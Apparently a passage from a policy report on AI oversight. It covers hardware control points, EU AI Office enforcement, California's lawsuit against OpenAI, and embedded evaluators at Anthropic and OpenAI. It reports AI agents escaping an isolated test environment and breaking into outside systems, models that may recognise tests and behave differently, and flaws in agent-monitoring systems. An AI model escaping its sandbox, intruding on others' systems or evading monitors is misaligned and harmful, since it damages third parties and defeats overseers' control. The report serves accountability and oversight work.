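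Rules on new hardware would also take longer to cover robots than chips. A rule on new chips could apply to about nine-tenths of AI compute after two years. If robot installations follow the federation's forecast and the stock keeps growing by 9% a year, a rule on every new robot from the start of 2026 would reach only about 22% of the stock by the end of 2027. A register of existing factories would therefore be more useful for robots than for chips, and would go out of date more slowly. But in an industrial explosion in which the stock doubled every year, new machines would make up at least three-quarters of it after two years.

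### Possible control points

The table compares five points where a government could apply a rule. None is an established way to govern AI, and the assessments are judgements based on how the industry works.

| Control point | What a rule could reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Precision gears | New humanoids and many new arms | Other companies can learn to make them |
| Motion controllers and motors | Most new robots | Large supply, with many other uses |
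| Factory registration | Existing and new robots at large sites | Many sites, which report on themselves |
| Update servers | Connected robots from one manufacturer | Robots that stay offline, or servers abroad |
| Data-centre compute | Robots that depend on large hosted models | Models that run on the robot itself |

Precision gears, or reducers, are the tightest component limit that Denain and Rivière found. A reducer turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid design they studied uses six:

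3 million reducers ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids a year

That calculation assumes no other industry gets any reducers. At 2025 production levels, humanoids needed only about 3% of the supply, so a licence for every reducer would mostly affect other machines. The limit is also temporary. Reducers need precision measured in micrometres rather than nanometres, and companies can make them without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and Chinese firms are already challenging the established Japanese suppliers. A reducer rule might slow a sudden expansion for a few years, but it wouldn't give any government the kind of leverage that ASML's machines do. Controllers and motors are less promising targets, since current supply could support several million humanoids a year.

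Factory registration would give officials a record of where large groups of robots are, which they currently lack. They could require registration only above a certain number of robots, which would exempt small workshops. The record would be more useful if factories also reported what they make and whether a general-purpose AI model controls their machines. Inspectors could count the robots during a visit, but checking the software would take longer and require different skills.

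Manufacturers' update servers are attractive places to apply rules because one server can reach thousands of robots. A regulator could require the operator to report any update that gave a large fleet new abilities, and to keep the previous version in case something went wrong. The same connection worries American officials, since whoever controls the server may be able to control the robots. Governments would probably trust this arrangement only if the server were in their own country or a close ally's.

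Compute may be a better control point than any robot part if the robots depend on large models in data centres. Binder uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, directing a million robots around the clock would take roughly 500,000 H100e, about 2.5% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Existing proposals for chip registers and cloud providers could reach most of that compute. But the brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and some of the computing will happen inside the robots. Unitree already plans to put Nvidia's Blackwell chips in one of its robots, and a robot with its own chip could keep working after a cloud provider closed its owner's account.

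Factory registers and update servers would work better together. If a manufacturer's server was in contact with 12,000 robots in a country but factories there had declared only 10,000 of them, officials would know to look for the other 2,000. They would still miss undeclared robots that never connect to a server, and a company with something to hide would have good reason to buy robots of that kind.

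## Whether regulators and auditors can enforce the rules

A legal duty on an AI developer has little effect unless someone can discover a breach and penalise it. The EU has been able to do both for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. In the United States, much of the checking still depends on what developers choose to allow.

### The EU's powers and staff

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has four main powers. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, traces each one to an article of the AI Act:

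1. It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92).
3. It can order a provider to correct a problem (Article 93), which may mean taking the model off the market.
4. It can fine the provider (Article 101).

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

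Lawyers disagree about the maximum fine for refusing to hand over information. Lawfare puts it at 1% or €7.5 million, while Mondaq puts it at 3% or €15 million. Article 101 as adopted in 2024 supports Mondaq, because it sets a single maximum for ignoring a request and for the other breaches. If the lower maximum applied, a company with something serious to hide might prefer the fine to handing over the evidence.

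How much a fine deters a company also depends on the chance of getting caught:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of a fine after detection × size of the fine

A developer with €10 billion in turnover would face a fine of up to €300 million. If it has a 10% chance of being caught and, once caught, a 50% chance of receiving the full fine, its expected penalty is only €15 million. Raising the chance of detection to 40% would increase the expected penalty to €60 million without any change in the law.

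The AI Office has few people to detect violations. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar number for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would increase the office's staff by about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

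METR has placed six people inside Anthropic. If the AI Office put a team that size in each of the five leading developers, it would need 30 people, or almost four-fifths of its AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems sensible, but it would leave little time for the smaller, efficient models that a compute threshold misses.

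National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* explains. These authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about market surveillance. This should worry anyone who hopes to govern AI mainly through rules on its use, because national authorities would do much of the enforcement.

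Fining American companies also carries a political risk. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. The more likely date is Monday 24 August, which Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

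One set of requests asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some news reports, including one cited earlier, say the 30 or so companies were asked about safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account links that number to copyright and training data. The number therefore shows little about how many developers the Commission is checking for dangerous models.

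The safety requests didn't go to every provider either. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, explained that officials had already held close talks with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission calls such talks its "first tool of choice". Talks can solve problems faster than a formal case, but outsiders can't see what the companies said or promised.

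The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) attributes this account to Euronews, which also found that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents.

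On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about the incidents, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Officials asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

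Virkkunen said an investigation could follow. By early December the Commission didn't appear to have announced a formal investigation, a correction order or a fine under the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta on 2 December, the day an AI Act ban on "nudification" systems took effect, but it sent them under the older Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

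Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and regulators normally start by asking questions, but the answers come from the companies under scrutiny. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for example about compute use and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office can punish a false answer only if someone else exposes it. It has opened complaint and whistleblower channels, which may be its cheapest source of evidence of false answers.

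### Law and promises in the United States

California has gone further than the EU by taking a developer to court. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rest on laws that apply to any business. The news reports don't mention SB 53, whose narrow definition of a critical incident may not cover the attack.

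California Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. At one violation per incident, the total would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the state's other demands matter more. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

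Federal powers over developers are weaker. CAISI could test Kimi K3 but could not delay it. The June order against Anthropic had a doubtful legal basis. The FRONTIER Act, which would create a power to suspend development, is still a bill.

The main federal arrangement for checking developers is currently a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The signatories were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

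| Instrument | Status | What can happen after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Binding | Correction orders, removal from the market and fines |
| California's nuisance and unfair competition laws | Binding, but the claims against OpenAI are unproven | Court orders, loss of profits and civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Nothing yet |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No penalty under the accord itself |
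| Pledges on embedded evaluators | Company promises, partly turned into contracts | Public criticism, and possibly a contract dispute |

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. Bonta argues, among other things, that OpenAI's safety assurances deceived the public. If a court agrees, a company that advertises outside audits and then obstructs them could face a similar claim. Such a ruling could also discourage companies from making specific promises.

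### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

An auditor with only outside access uses a model much as a customer would. That is enough to find out whether the model can write a working attack or refuses a dangerous request. Such tests usually take place shortly before release, on a finished version of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why they aren't enough:

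- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release.
- Safety depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing the finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its argument is sound, because testing a finished model can't show how its maker supervised it during development.

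An auditor with access to company records can answer questions about the company itself. METR analysed Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed its employees to find out whether its development was speeding up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's conclusion that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up was due to AI. Benchmark scores from outside the company could have suggested the speed-up but would have given little evidence of how much AI contributed to it.

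The auditor still depends on the company for records and for permission to publish. An auditor who receives only a selection of files can't easily tell what is missing. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. METR's researchers also disagreed about some of the results.

Evaluators who work inside the company can ask to see systems that nobody thought to include. In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Someone testing a public model from outside would have had almost no chance of finding them.

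This was a good result for two researchers working over three weeks, but the pilot also showed that such a review can leave a lot unsettled. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. A financial auditor would normally return the following year to check, but a one-off pilot doesn't guarantee a follow-up review.

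### Whether developers have kept their September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access".

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first arrangement to give an outside evaluator, METR, employee-level access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to them.

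Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company is setting up three levels of access, and METR is the only organisation at the top level. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information than those at the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level.

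OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It will set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
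- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

The table compares the terms of METR's work at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four questions about whether models subvert control |
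| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Approved employees, with others only after involving OpenAI |
| Publication | No company veto, narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| Right to discuss redactions | Yes | Yes |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee who is worried about a safety problem may therefore have to tell OpenAI before discussing it in depth with an assessor, which is likely to discourage the most useful conversations.

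Apollo also can't report what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks OpenAI may plausibly have met its weaker commitment under the White House accord. His assessment is fair. Anthropic has largely done what it promised, though so far with only one organisation. OpenAI has arranged several useful investigations, but they give assessors far less access than an employee has. METR's first reports from its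 embedded work at either company will be better evidence than the announcements.

The arrangement gives outsiders real access, but it doesn't make even Anthropic "auditable" in the sense used here, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. METR can only publish what it finds, whereas bank examiners work for an authority that can discipline the bank.

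European law may provide a stronger basis for outside audits. Virkkunen has said that the AI Act requires companies with very capable models to have outside experts test those models. If the Commission set minimum terms for the auditors' access, such as private interviews with staff and a right to publish, companies would no longer decide alone how much an auditor could see.

### Who pays for audits and who approves the auditors

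Developers currently choose their own auditors, and no public body accredits the auditors. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

Existing evaluators are funded in different ways. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but they give it model access and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Losing these would harm METR, so it isn't fully independent. Accenture, a consultancy, expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, as does Anthropic, for a combined total of at least $400 million a year. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a report that frightened them could hurt its sales.

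Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. These conditions are reasonable, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is a harder case. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but counting help for OpenAI's own researchers as an independent audit would be misleading.

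To reduce these conflicts, developers could pay a levy to a public body that would appoint the auditors. Companies would still pay for the audits but couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding. The public body would also need to check auditors' skills and security, because a careless auditor could leak a company's secrets. Companies' fear of leaks is legitimate, and Reuters reported in October that it was one reason Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

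Accreditation risks protecting a few large consultancies from competition. Few people can assess a frontier model well, and many of them have worked for the companies they would assess. A rule that excluded all former employees would leave very few auditors. OpenAI's protocols instead include "cool off periods" and require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. Legislators could adopt similar rules, as long as someone other than the developer enforced them.

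### The Hugging Face attack as a test

The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of whether authorities could oversee a developer's internal work. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice in full, but its agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment during a test the company was running itself. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July 2026.

The authorities don't appear to have detected the attack themselves. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general began investigating only after the attack. The AI Office sent its first information requests 34 days after OpenAI's announcement and asked specific questions about the incidents 108 days after the announcement. California sued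 10 days later.

The four levels of coverage help show where oversight broke down:

- **Visible:** Governments knew about OpenAI and many of its models and data centres, but not about what was happening inside this test.
- **Bound:** OpenAI had legal duties in general. Whether they covered an internal test is disputed, especially as one of the two models involved hadn't been released.
- **Auditable:** No outside authority was in a position to check the test environment or the company's monitoring before the attack.
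- **Enforceable:** The EU's power to fine model providers took effect 12 days after the announcement.

The clearest failure was therefore at the auditable level. A larger fine would have done little to help a regulator who couldn't see the problem coming. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping the test environment. If he is right, an auditor with access to the company's logs might have found those signs before anyone outside was harmed. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring a few weeks later make this more plausible, though they don't prove it.

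Incident reporting only partly solves the problem. AI companies must report serious incidents to the EU immediately (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*), and Virkkunen said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports. But she said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought one reason was that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, so companies must also be required to monitor their agents, and someone independent has to test that monitoring.

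The victims of an attack also need to hear about it quickly. ITPro includes the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that came to light after the Hugging Face disclosure. The EU requires reports to the AI Office and California requires reports to the state, so a company could comply with both laws without telling the Australian government that its systems had been affected. Either law could usefully add a deadline for warning the owner of any system that an AI agent had entered, wherever that owner was. The developer might not yet know how the agent got in, but the owner could start closing accounts and checking for stolen data.
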